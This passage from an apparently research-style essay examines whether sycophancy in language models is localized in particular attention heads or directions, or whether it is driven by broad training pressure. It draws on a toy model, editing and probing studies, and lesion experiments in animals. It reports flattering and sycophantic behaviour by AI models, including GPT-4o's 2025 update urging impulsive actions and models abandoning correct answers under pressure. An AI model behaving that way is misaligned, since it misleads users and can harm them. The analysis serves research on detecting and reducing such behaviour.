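and its slope with respect to the logit is P(1 − P). This slope is the training pressure on the logit. It is 0.045 in the intact model, which already agrees nearly every time and has little to gain. After the cut it is 0.25, more than five times as large.

The pressure can have an effect only if the cues have another way to reach the answer. We therefore give each cue a bypass weight that leads directly to the logit and starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.4, each training step adds 0.4 × P(1 − P) to each of the ten weights, which raises the logit by 4 × P(1 − P).

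| State of the model | Logit | P(agree) | Pressure on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Pathway ablated | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| After 1 training step | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| After 2 steps | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.123 |
| After 3 steps | 2.28 | 0.91 | 0.084 |

Agreement has almost returned although the pathway is still missing. If the experimenter now restored s, the logit would be 5.28 and the model would agree 99.5% of the time, more often than at the start. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism in real models, in which opposing a sycophancy direction while the model trains on sycophantic answers may cause the weights to compensate, leaving the model more sycophantic once the opposition ends.

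The ablated model stays at 0.50 if training stops, or if it continues but both answers earn the same reward. The training pressure is the difference between the two rewards multiplied by P(1 − P), so it is zero when the rewards are equal and pushes towards disagreement when disagreement earns more.

This result depends partly on how the example is set up. Agreement falls to exactly 50% because every cue acts through s and nothing else affects the answer. A real model also has knowledge that favours the correct answer. If that knowledge subtracts 2 from the logit, the intact model agrees 73% of the time and the ablated model 12%, and three training steps raise the ablated model's agreement only to 44%.

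The pressure rises after the cut only because the cut leaves the model with an intermediate rate of agreement. If the cut had reduced agreement to 1%, the pressure would be about 0.01, less than before, because training would have almost no agreeing answers to reward. This effect appears as the factor p(1 − p) in Shapira and colleagues' formula.

If the bypass weights were absent or training could not change them, agreement would stay at 0.50 however large the reward. The speed of recovery depends on the learning rate and on how many bypass weights are learning at once. With a single cue of weight 2 in place of the ten, the ablation still gives 0.50, but three training steps raise agreement only to 0.57. A learning rate ten times higher would remove that difference, so fast recovery does not prove that the source is broad.

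Most importantly, the example has ten cues in its upstream computation but only one reward in its training signal. The ablation gives the same result for ten cues and for one, and agreement returns because the reward continues. The example therefore supports the claim that cutting a pathway can leave the cause of a behaviour in place, but not the further claim that the cause is spread over the whole training signal.

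### Whether a model that is no longer training needs more than the cut

Someone who has to run a model, rather than explain it, could accept all of this without worrying. Once the weights are frozen, training no longer rewards agreement or builds a bypass, so the ablated model in the example stays at 0.50.

This objection is correct, and the usual claim that the cut leaves "the pressure" intact is therefore misleading for a frozen model. The cut leaves the ten cue weights of 0.2 from earlier training, which have no effect while s is missing. If a developer makes the cut after all training ends, and tests show that it works on the prompts users will send, the developer can stop the sycophancy without knowing where it came from.

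These conditions are demanding, though, and much depends on whether the intervention blocks the pathway or only pushes against it. Ablating s brings the agreement rate to 50% for any number of cues. Steering that subtracts a fixed 3 from the logit does the same when there are ten cues, but with fifteen the logit is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and the model agrees 82% of the time.

Real prompts do vary in this way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, without retraining them, by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A fixed correction tuned on questions without a profile might therefore be too weak for an assistant that uses stored information about its users.

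Companies also keep training the models they offer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, each with new post-training. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on when the developer cuts the pathway. If the developer finds the pathway again after each update and cuts it as the last step, the edited model faces no further training pressure, but if the developer edits the weights once and trains the next version from them, the situation in the table applies.

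### Whether the source in training may be narrow after all

The evidence that sycophancy has a broad source comes mostly from ordinary training mixtures. In a particular model, though, one reward might account for most of the sycophancy. It would then be wrong to attribute the behaviour to the whole training signal, and developers could remove that reward.

The best-known case of sycophancy seems to fit this view. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that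 the update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses.

That account describes more than one cause, however, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, something else in the training was already pushing the model towards agreement before the update.

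A small new reward can then have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward favours correcting the user by 1.0 and everything else in training favours agreeing by 0.8, so the net push is 0.2 towards correction. A new reward that adds 0.3 for agreement reverses it. Comparing the model before and after would correctly identify the new reward as the cause of the change, but that reward supplies less than a third of the total pull towards agreement.

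OpenAI's account can't settle which description is right. OpenAI doesn't describe a training run that left out only the feedback signal, and restoring the old version undid all the changes together. It also says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. The case is good evidence that a limited change to the rewards can make a model much more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that user ratings were the main source, and it provides no evidence about which heads or directions carried the change.

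If the source of sycophancy did prove to be narrow in some model, this view would be wrong that broad training pressure produced the behaviour there. But the heads that express the behaviour would still be different from the reward that produced it, and training on that reward could still restore the behaviour after those heads were cut.

### What this view predicts

This view differs most clearly from the view that sycophancy is superficial in what it predicts about further training after caving has been removed. The test should use ordinary post-training on data that nobody selected for sycophancy, because almost any model would learn to agree if it were rewarded for agreeing. Under ordinary post-training, caving should not return if it was a thin addition, but it should return through other components if the heads are a common pathway for a broad training signal. The common-pathway view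 also predicts that caving won't return in a matching run whose training signal no longer favours agreement. Without that second run, an experimenter could not tell renewed pressure from a general tendency of damaged models to repair themselves.

This view also predicts that developers can reduce sycophancy by changing the training signal while the pathway stays where it was. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* compares Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share pretrained weights but differ in their later training. Sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold from 3.1 to 3.3, but the share of influential heads that sycophancy has in common with lying hardly changed. If these heads were the source of the sycophancy, one would expect such a large fall to alter their role. But Meta's two training recipes probably differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show which change in the signal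 mattered.

If this view is right, cutting the pathway should also block other things that pass through it, as cutting a motor nerve stops every reflex that uses the muscle. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports an overlap between sycophancy and reasonable updating that fits this prediction. Without the shared weights, the models followed outside sources less, whether doing so would have made the answer better or worse, but they still learned arbitrary labels normally from examples in the prompt. The loss was therefore specific to taking account of claims about the answer. If the superficial view were right, removing the weights should have reduced sycophancy with less effect on reasonable updating.

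One result goes against the strongest version of this view, in which training pressure always produces the behaviour by another route. *Shaping & Monitoring* describes an experiment that penalized a model for relying on its sycophancy direction during DPO. In the worked example, a penalty on s would push the cues onto their bypass weights, but in the experiment sycophancy did not rise, although the training data were the same. The model also kept the other gains from the training, and a new probe could still read the concept from its activations afterwards. Either no easy bypass existed, or the pressure in that run was too weak to create one.

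## The view that control at one place does not show the behaviour is located there

Both views above assume that sycophancy in the intact model runs through the heads and directions that experimenters change. A developer can remove a thin addition only if it has a location, and a final common pathway has to be the route that the influences take. Often the only evidence for this assumption is that changing those heads or directions changed the behaviour. On a third view, this evidence is weak because a change elsewhere might have worked as well.

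### Where a model carries a fact and where an edit works

The argument began with factual knowledge. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Causal tracing is used to find the layers that carry such a fact, and ROME overwrites the fact by changing one weight matrix in one multi-layer perceptron. ROME's default layer in GPT-J, layer 6, came from tracing results averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact predicts where editing that fact will work.

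Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The experimenter adds random noise to the words that name the subject, which in the Space Needle example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run into a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns. For many of the 652 facts traced, the layers that mattered most lay outside the range that editing methods usually change.

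ROME was still able to make the model give a false answer, such as a different city. Editing layer 6 achieved 99% of the greatest possible increase in that answer's probability, and editing any other layer tested except the last achieved over 96%. If an edit worked by replacing the stored fact, editing layer 6 should have worked best for facts that tracing found there. But the correlation between tracing results and editing success at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

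Those last figures partly reflect a ceiling, because when nearly every edit succeeds there is little variation left to explain, and much of it probably comes from the last layer. But the success at almost every layer matters more here, because it means an edit can override a fact that the model carries somewhere else. Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing the true answer and strengthening it. Tracing helped only when the edit also used noised input, and then it explained about 3% more of the variation. They concluded that tracing and editing address different questions. They tested two models on short factual prompts.

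Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defended a narrower link between location and editing. They argued that tracing a fact by its effect on the output tends to select components that extract and format the answer, rather than the earlier layers that look the fact up. They trained three models to associate athletes with the wrong sport, changing the same number of weights at each type of site. Then they retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old knowledge returned after edits at sites chosen by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits at the look-up layers. Location therefore affected how well an edit withstood retraining, even though edits at many sites worked at first. Only one of their tasks allowed this comparison, since relearning was too easy or too hard in the others.

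### An experiment on truthfulness with random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked the same question about attention heads and truthfulness, a behaviour closer to sycophancy. They used TruthfulQA and Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's Llama-7B with 1,024 heads.

They first repeated a standard method. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered each of these heads along the difference between its average activations for truthful and false answers. The score was truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a model could not do well by refusing to answer. For comparison, they steered 16 random heads, and repeated this with 16 different random sets.

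Steering the chosen heads worked much better than steering random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, the probability of a difference this large if the choice of heads didn't matter). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 chosen heads.

However, the comparison favours the chosen heads. The same activations determine which heads to choose and which way to push them. Where a probe does badly, the steering direction may be mostly noise, so steering there could fail because the direction was bad rather than because the head was unsuitable. A fair test of a site requires the best edit that the site allows.

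Wang and Veitch looked for that edit with a preference objective. They paired a truthful answer y⁺ with a false answer y⁻ to the same question x, and measured how far an edit raises the odds of the truthful one. If π₀ gives the original model's probabilities and π the edited model's, this gain is

G = log[π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)] − log[π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

Training minimizes the sum of (G − 1/(2τ))² over all pairs. τ ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the target for G ranged from 5 down to 1. A gain of 1 multiplies the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by about 2.7. Overshooting the target raises the loss as much as undershooting it by the same amount, which limits how far the model drifts.

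The next step was to confine the edit to particular heads. In each layer, a matrix W converts the combined output o of all the heads into what they add to the residual stream. The edit adds one more term:

added term = ⟨a, o⟩ · W b

Training determines the two lists of numbers a and b. The product ⟨a, o⟩ is a single number that sets the strength of the edit for each text, and b sets its direction. Each head has its own section of b, so setting the other sections to zero restricts the edit to the chosen heads. Ordinary steering has the same form, but its strength is fixed and its direction comes from averages instead of training.

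With no restriction on heads, this training produced nearly perfect combined truthfulness and informativeness, which the team used as the benchmark for tuning the whole model. Edits restricted to the 16 chosen heads did about as well, and edits restricted to the same random heads that had barely responded to ordinary steering often did too.

Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried single heads. They drew 24 at random and trained an edit for each. Five matched the benchmark, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. That proportion would give about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be under 100 or over 400. The other 19 did not match, so heads are not interchangeable. But if an experimenter can control a behaviour equally well from any of dozens of unrelated heads, a successful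 edit at one of them does not show that the behaviour is located there.

The heads with accurate probes still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of given answers instead of judging what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", but they don't regard the evidence as rigorous. The edit is also less local than it sounds, because the formula as written restricts only b. An edit that acts through one head can still set its strength from the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

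The experiment did not measure sycophancy, but it bears on some of the evidence for the superficial view. Pinpoint tuning is a trained edit at chosen heads, so its success would show that those heads are special only if tuning an equal number of random heads worked less well. Genadi and colleagues compared their steering with steering along random directions in attention heads, which mainly tests the choice of direction, not of heads.

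### A capitulation direction that failed validation

Some directions may not exist. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a capitulation direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions and then faced plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a remark that everyone else disagreed. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%.

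The team recorded the residual stream at the last position before the second answer. For each question on which a model caved to some challenges and resisted others, they took the difference between the average activations for caving and for resisting, then averaged these differences over questions. They scored the resulting direction by the probability that it ranks a random case of caving above a random case of resisting, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

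| Check | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the same cases that defined the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Score on questions left out when defining it | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Score that shuffled labels can reach by chance | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Minimum for a usable direction, fixed in advance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Same procedure, detecting whether the user objected at all | 1.000 | 1.000 |

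The first check, scoring the direction on its own data, is misleading. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the direction scored 0.814 on its own data and between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. Each case had 1,536 activation values, about thirty times the number of cases, so some direction would have separated the cases under almost any labelling. On questions left out of the calculation, the pilot score fell to 0.53. The team left out whole questions because the four challenges to one question share most of their text, so a direction fitted to three of them is in effect fitted to the fourth as well.

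They then shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure, to find what score meaningless labels would produce. Llama's direction did no better than that. Qwen's did slightly better, but its score was the best of 28 layers, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated. Both fell well short of the 0.70 threshold. The team had planned to ablate the direction only if it passed, so they ran no ablation, and the study provides no evidence about causal control.

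Aamir and Bin Adil do not conclude that sycophancy has no internal representation. They tested small models at one position in the text, using a single direction to cover four kinds of challenge. If different kinds of pressure act through different heads, as Chen, Ying and colleagues found in a larger Llama model, averaging over them could hide several real signals. The final check is also easy to pass, because prompts with and without an objection differ in length and format, so it shows that the procedure finds strong signals but not that it would find moderate ones.

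Aamir and Bin Adil's result seems to conflict with the near-perfect probe that Genadi and colleagues trained on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B. Model size may explain part of the difference. Timing may also contribute, since the contrasting examples in Genadi and colleagues' dataset include the model's second reply. A probe applied at the end of such a dialogue could score well by detecting an apology already in the text, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil's direction was used to predict caving before the model wrote anything.

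Steering along an invalid direction can still appear to work. In Genadi and colleagues' experiment, steering Llama's attention heads along even random directions reduced caving.

### Whether ablation and patching escape the problem

Defenders of localization can reply that optimizing an edit is a small amount of training. The edit may install a behaviour at a place that had nothing to do with it before, in which case it would not show how the original model worked.

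In the made-up model from the previous section, where ten cues act through one quantity s, an experimenter could also control agreement from an unrelated component. Suppose they train an edit there to subtract 3 from the logit for agreement. Agreement falls from 95% to 50%, just as it does when they ablate s. But the cues don't act through that component, and ablating it in the original model would change nothing.

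So the random-head result does not show that truthfulness is located nowhere in Alpaca. The edit also seems unlikely to have created truthfulness from nothing. A single-head edit learns only 4,096 numbers for a and 128 for b, which could hardly store the answers to the questions the team kept out of training. The model could probably already answer many of those questions truthfully, and the edit made it do so more often. If so, training added a new way to control an existing ability.

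However, the reply explains why a successful edit does not show where a behaviour is located. The same explanation applies to ordinary steering, which also adds something the model did not compute.

A stronger reply is that Wang and Veitch's result does not undermine the evidence from ablation and patching, because these methods test what a model already does. When Chen, Ying and colleagues patched Llama's opinion heads, they used only activations that the model itself had produced, so no training could have installed anything. Gupta and colleagues also showed that resetting their eight heads worked far better than resetting random heads.

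But ablation needs more care than the reply suggests. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together, so it did not remove individual heads. A corrected version gave results almost uncorrelated with the original's (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

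Even the correct ablation left doubt about what the heads did. On a word-copying task, ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But it also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about two thirds as much. The extra harm to copying could have been due to chance (p = 0.078), and the evidence for it was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang also points out that head outputs are never exactly zero in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input.

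Patching from a plain run largely avoids that last problem, because the replacement is an output that the head really produces. Patching a direction is less safe than patching a whole head. Wang and Veitch cite work showing that patching only part of an activation can act through a parallel route that is normally dormant.

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a form of patching, identifies where a model carries information but not the best place to edit the model. A developer therefore can't assume that the heads patching picks out are the ones to retrain.

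### Readable, controllable and responsible sites

Three different claims can lie behind the statement that sycophancy is "in" certain heads.

| Claim about a site | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: its activations reveal whether the model will cave | A probe predicts caving on unseen questions better than it predicts shuffled labels | Whether the model uses this information |
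| Controllable: changing it changes caving | An edit reduces caving without spoiling other answers | Whether the intact model caves by way of this site |
| Responsible: its normal activity produces the caving | Restoring its plain-run output restores the answer, and doing so at comparable sites does not | Whether the site forms the preference or only relays it |

A probe can read information from a site even when steering there does not reliably change behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a case outside sycophancy. A probe could tell from a Gemma model's activations whether earlier gains or losses in the prompt had been realized, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in multimodal models,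 probes work best once a representation has fully formed, while steering works best somewhat earlier, before the model has settled on a word.

There is also a mathematical reason for the gap between probing and steering. Suppose two activation values are each 1 higher on average when a model caves, but the variance within each group is 1 for the first value and 9 for the second. The best probe divides each difference by its variance, so it gives the second value one-ninth the weight of the first. Steering along the probe's direction then barely moves the second value, although caving changes both equally. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from the best probe to the plain difference of averages, adjusting the strength so that each disturbed neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the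 best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

A site can also be controllable without being responsible for the behaviour, as the random heads in Alpaca probably were. Responsibility is the hardest of the three to establish, and the evidence for it is strongest for Llama's opinion heads. Patching shows that these heads transmit the user's answer, but not whether the preference for that answer forms there or earlier in the model.

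## What lesion and stimulation experiments on brains show about the source of a behaviour

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when damage to one part of a brain stops a behaviour. The part may produce the behaviour, relay signals from the part that does, or support other parts that produce it. A single lesion can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also check whether the behaviour recovers, damage a second area, record from other areas, or compare temporary silencing with permanent damage. These methods can be adapted to test the heads and directions that control sycophancy.

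### Relieving parkinsonism without restoring the lost cells

Parkinson's disease results from the loss of dopamine-producing neurons in the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain. In monkeys, the compound MPTP depletes dopamine and then kills many of these neurons, and the animals develop tremor, stiffness and slow movement, as patients do (*Lessons from the analysis of nonhuman primates for understanding human aging*).

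Bergman, Wichmann and DeLong (1990), in *Reversal of experimental parkinsonism by lesions of the subthalamic nucleus*, tested whether a second region, the subthalamic nucleus, contributes to the symptoms. Earlier work had suggested that this nucleus becomes overactive in parkinsonism. They destroyed it in monkeys that MPTP had already made parkinsonian. The lesions reduced all the major motor disturbances in the limbs on the opposite side of the body, including lack of movement, rigidity and tremor.

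The overactive subthalamic nucleus was a link between the loss of dopamine cells and the symptoms, so destroying it relieved the symptoms without restoring the cells. Wichmann, Bergman and DeLong later inactivated the nucleus with drugs and reported, in *The primate subthalamic nucleus. III. Changes in motor behavior and neuronal activity*, changes both in movement and in the activity of the internal pallidum, which receives output from the nucleus.

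Bergman and colleagues knew that the disease did not originate in the subthalamic nucleus because they had caused it themselves with MPTP. An experimenter who saw only the effect of the subthalamic lesion could have mistaken the nucleus for the origin. The equivalent for a language model would be to deliberately train it to be sycophantic, so that the experimenter knows what caused the behaviour before looking for the heads that express it.

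The distinction between source and pathway mattered less for treatment. The monkey experiments led to surgery on the subthalamic nucleus and to deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes act on the same place. Patients benefit from a weaker tremor wherever it originates, and a developer can similarly benefit from cutting a sycophancy pathway in a frozen model. However, parkinsonism is not a learned behaviour, and the monkeys had no teaching signal that could have brought the symptoms back by another route, as further training could for sycophancy.

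### Two routes to the same behaviour

Eye movements in monkeys are a standard example of a behaviour that the brain can produce by two routes. Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field, an area of cortex, or the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, makes the eyes jump. Destroying one of these areas causes a deficit that mostly passes, but destroying both causes a lasting one. Stimulation alone would therefore identify each area as a control site, while a lesion of either, tested after the monkey had mostly recovered, would suggest that the animal does not need it.

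The method of interference also affects the result. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, compare two findings about the frontal eye field in people. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at holding back eye movements, but people became better at it when researchers briefly disrupted the same area with magnetic pulses through the skull.

Hearing also involves two brain areas that can each compensate for the loss of the other. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews an experiment that cooled the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area called the dorsal zone, first separately and then together. Earlier studies had attributed large deficits in locating sounds to the loss of the primary area. But deficits of that size appeared only when both areas were cooled, which suggests that earlier experimenters had often silenced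 the dorsal zone by accident.

How much brain damage impairs an animal also depends on whether the task has an easy solution. In one task that Slonina and colleagues describe, animals had to tell a rising sweep of sound from a falling one. Damage to auditory cortex severely impaired them when both sweeps covered the same frequencies. When the frequencies only partly overlapped, the animals could rely on the first or last frequency they heard, and the impairment was mild. An ablation that seems harmless on one kind of question may therefore impair a language model on a harder one.

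Some pairs of sites are the left and right copies of one structure. In *Recovery of Impaired Songs Following Unilateral But Not Bilateral Lesions of Nucleus*, Coleman and Vu damaged the nucleus uvaeformis, part of the network that controls song in adult zebra finches. The birds recovered their songs after damage on one side but not after damage on both. In the recovered songs, each syllable sounded normal again, but the order of the syllables differed slightly. The remaining parts of a network can thus restore a behaviour in a slightly changed form.

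A simple calculation makes the comparison between single and double cuts precise. Let loss(A) be the drop in performance when only site A is silent, and loss(A and B) the drop when both are. Then

excess loss = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

Suppose an animal normally locates 90 of 100 sounds, but only 85 with brain site A silenced, 80 with site B silenced and 20 with both silenced. Silencing both causes a loss of 70, which exceeds the sum of the separate losses (5 and 10) by 55. This excess is evidence that each site can compensate for the loss of the other. If the sites contributed independently, the excess would be near zero. If they were successive steps in a single pathway, silencing either one would cause the full loss of 70, and the excess would be −70. A negative excess can also arise when performance has fallen as low as it can go.

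*Decoding the Neural Circuit Underlying Context‐Cue Association in Retrieval of Morphine Reward* (2026) describes two brain regions that act as something closer to a chain. Mice had learned to prefer a compartment in which they had received morphine. Silencing excitatory neurons in either the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex reduced the time they spent there. The experimenters then silenced one region while activating the other, in both combinations, and the preference was still impaired. Extra activity in one region did not make up for silencing the other, as one would expect if the mice needed both.

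### A part that must work but does not carry the song

Zebra finches learn a courtship song, a fixed series of syllables that differs from bird to bird. Researchers believe a brain area called HVC generates the song's timing. A smaller area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC.

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected a drug that silences neurons into Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. Most sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and resembled the unstructured babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no such effect, so the degradation was not caused by the drug spreading to HVC. From these results alone, an experimenter could easily have concluded that Nif stores part of the song.

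Permanent lesions suggested the opposite. The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five other birds. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were similar to those before surgery. They had not sung since the surgery, so they could not have relearned the song by practising.

To find out what happened during those two days, the team implanted some electrodes that could destroy Nif on one side and others that recorded from HVC. In four birds the lesion removed more than 80% of Nif. Spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once, then recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs had returned to their earlier form, and so had the pattern of HVC activity during singing. Lesions that destroyed more of Nif disturbed HVC more at first.

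The birds' songs probably recovered because HVC neurons adjusted their own sensitivity after losing their usual input from Nif. Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons activates the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity moved slowly along the chain and often stopped early. When the simulated neurons could adjust their thresholds, activity reached the end of the chain again. After the lesion, real birds also sang more slowly and broke off early more often, then recovered. The team could not exclude other mechanisms.

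A similar mismatch appeared in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug or stimulating it with light disrupted the timing of the presses and the paw movements. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed could still perform the skill when tested five to ten days later. One rat received the drug and later a lesion of the same area. The drug disrupted its movements, but ten days after the lesion its skill was unaffected.

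Otchy and colleagues use these cases to distinguish permissive parts from instructive ones. A permissive part must be active for a behaviour to occur but supplies no essential information about what the behaviour should be. An instructive part supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif appears to be permissive for an adult bird's song, because HVC can produce the song without Nif after a period of adjustment.

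A brain area's role depends on the behaviour and on when the experimenter tests it. Nif provides early auditory input that young birds need to learn a song by imitation, and rats need motor cortex to learn the lever skill. A component could therefore be necessary for learning a behaviour but not for performing it afterwards. Similarly, the heads a trained model uses for sycophancy may not be the heads through which training acted.

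Karl Deisseroth, who pioneered the use of light to control neurons, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations had different effects. He told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that the brain operates on several time scales and that any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

### Distinguishing a permissive part from a replaceable one

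Recovery after a lesion does not prove that a part was permissive, because another circuit may have learned to take over its function. Mice recover a whisker-based skill within about two days of losing the relevant cortex, but only if they can practise. Mice trained to tell two tones apart recover within hours of damage to the auditory cortex, but they do not recover when the same area is silenced for a similar period. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the earlier studies that found both results.

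Quintana and colleagues designed a test with three stages for the primary visual cortex, or V1, in mice trained to detect faint patterns:

1. They silenced V1 briefly with light, on about a third of trials.
2. They silenced it for the whole of each session, on six consecutive days.
3. They returned to brief silencing.

In the first stage, the mice did much worse on trials with the light on. In the second, they recovered on the first full day of continuous silencing, when their detection threshold no longer differed significantly from the threshold without light. In the third, the deficit returned on the first day and by the end was as large as it was originally.

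The return of the deficit under brief silencing is evidence against two other explanations. If V1 had only been supplying a steady input to some other area, and that area had adjusted to its absence, brief silencing should no longer have caused a deficit. The same would be true if the mice had permanently switched to another circuit. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the circuit mice normally use for this task and that other regions can take over while it is unavailable.

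The mice's success rate in the first fifth of a session of continuous silencing was about the same as at the end of the session before. This suggests that the other area did not adjust during each session and then readjust overnight because V1 worked normally between sessions. If it had, the mice should have performed badly at the start of every session.

Continuous light reduced firing in V1 by 76% on average, so the mice may have learned to use the weaker signal that remained. This explanation is less likely because seven mice with V1 destroyed also recovered much but not all of their ability within about a week. But the lesions led to a large loss of neurons in the part of the thalamus that sends input to V1, which could have caused the lasting deficit.

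A behaviour can also recover without its circuit returning to its original state. Torok's *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* describes zebra finches in which a toxin permanently blocked inhibitory neurons in HVC. Their songs deteriorated and then recovered over more than 70 days. Even after full recovery, spontaneous firing remained lower than normal in HVC and higher than normal in the area it controls. Songs also recovered in birds that had lost LMAN, a nucleus essential to song learning in young birds, so adults can evidently restore a song without the area they needed to learn it.

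### A local intervention that removed a learned preference

*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues that is evidence that a local cut can remove a learned behaviour for good. Mice that receive cocaine in a particular place come to prefer that place. While the mice were there, the experimenters tagged the active cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus whose cells together map the surroundings. The tagged cells made up 6% of the main type of neuron in CA1.

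When the experimenters silenced the tagged cells with light, other cells that had been quiet became active and an alternative map emerged. They used this map to recode the cocaine-paired place as neutral, and afterwards the preference for it had disappeared completely. This is the strongest brain case for the view that a change in a few places can remove a learned behaviour.

But the animal's hippocampus could still form a new association after the silencing, and the neutral map replaced the old one. A frozen language model can't learn after an ablation, so the closer counterpart of this experiment would be to ablate a sycophancy pathway and keep it blocked while training the model on truthful answers.

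Another experiment on cocaine preference produced only a temporary effect. In *The Projection From Ventral CA1, Not Prefrontal Cortex, to Nucleus Accumbens Core*, light silenced the connections from the hippocampus to a region involved in reward while mice chose where to go, and the mice spent less time in the cocaine-paired compartment. When tested again a day later without light, they no longer differed from the other mice. Silencing the connections from the prefrontal cortex had no effect even during the first test. Silencing the hippocampal connections suppressed the use of the memory but left the memory in place, much as steering only suppresses caving.

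The choice of cells also mattered in a fear experiment described by Denny and colleagues. Researchers made about 15% of the neurons in the amygdala more excitable, so that they were more likely to help store a fear memory. Destroying those neurons later abolished the memory, but destroying an equal number chosen at random did not. The random group was a control, like the random heads in experiments on language models.

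Manipulating a whole brain region can have different effects from manipulating a few of its cells. Silencing the whole dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, impairs the formation of new memories but often leaves recall intact. Silencing only the 6% to 9% of its cells that were active during learning impairs both. Activating most of the area disrupts memory, but activating the 4% to 6% of cells that took part in learning can bring the memory back. For this reason, Denny and colleagues prefer to ask under what conditions a region is necessary.

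A local intervention can also succeed when a memory is stored in many places. In the last century, Karl Lashley damaged one area after another in rodents that had learned mazes and visual tasks, and never found a single place where the memory was stored. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* (2022) reports on experiments that reactivated tagged cells with light. So the cells that Trouche and colleagues tagged may have been a decisive part of a wider memory.

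### When a method makes different causes look alike

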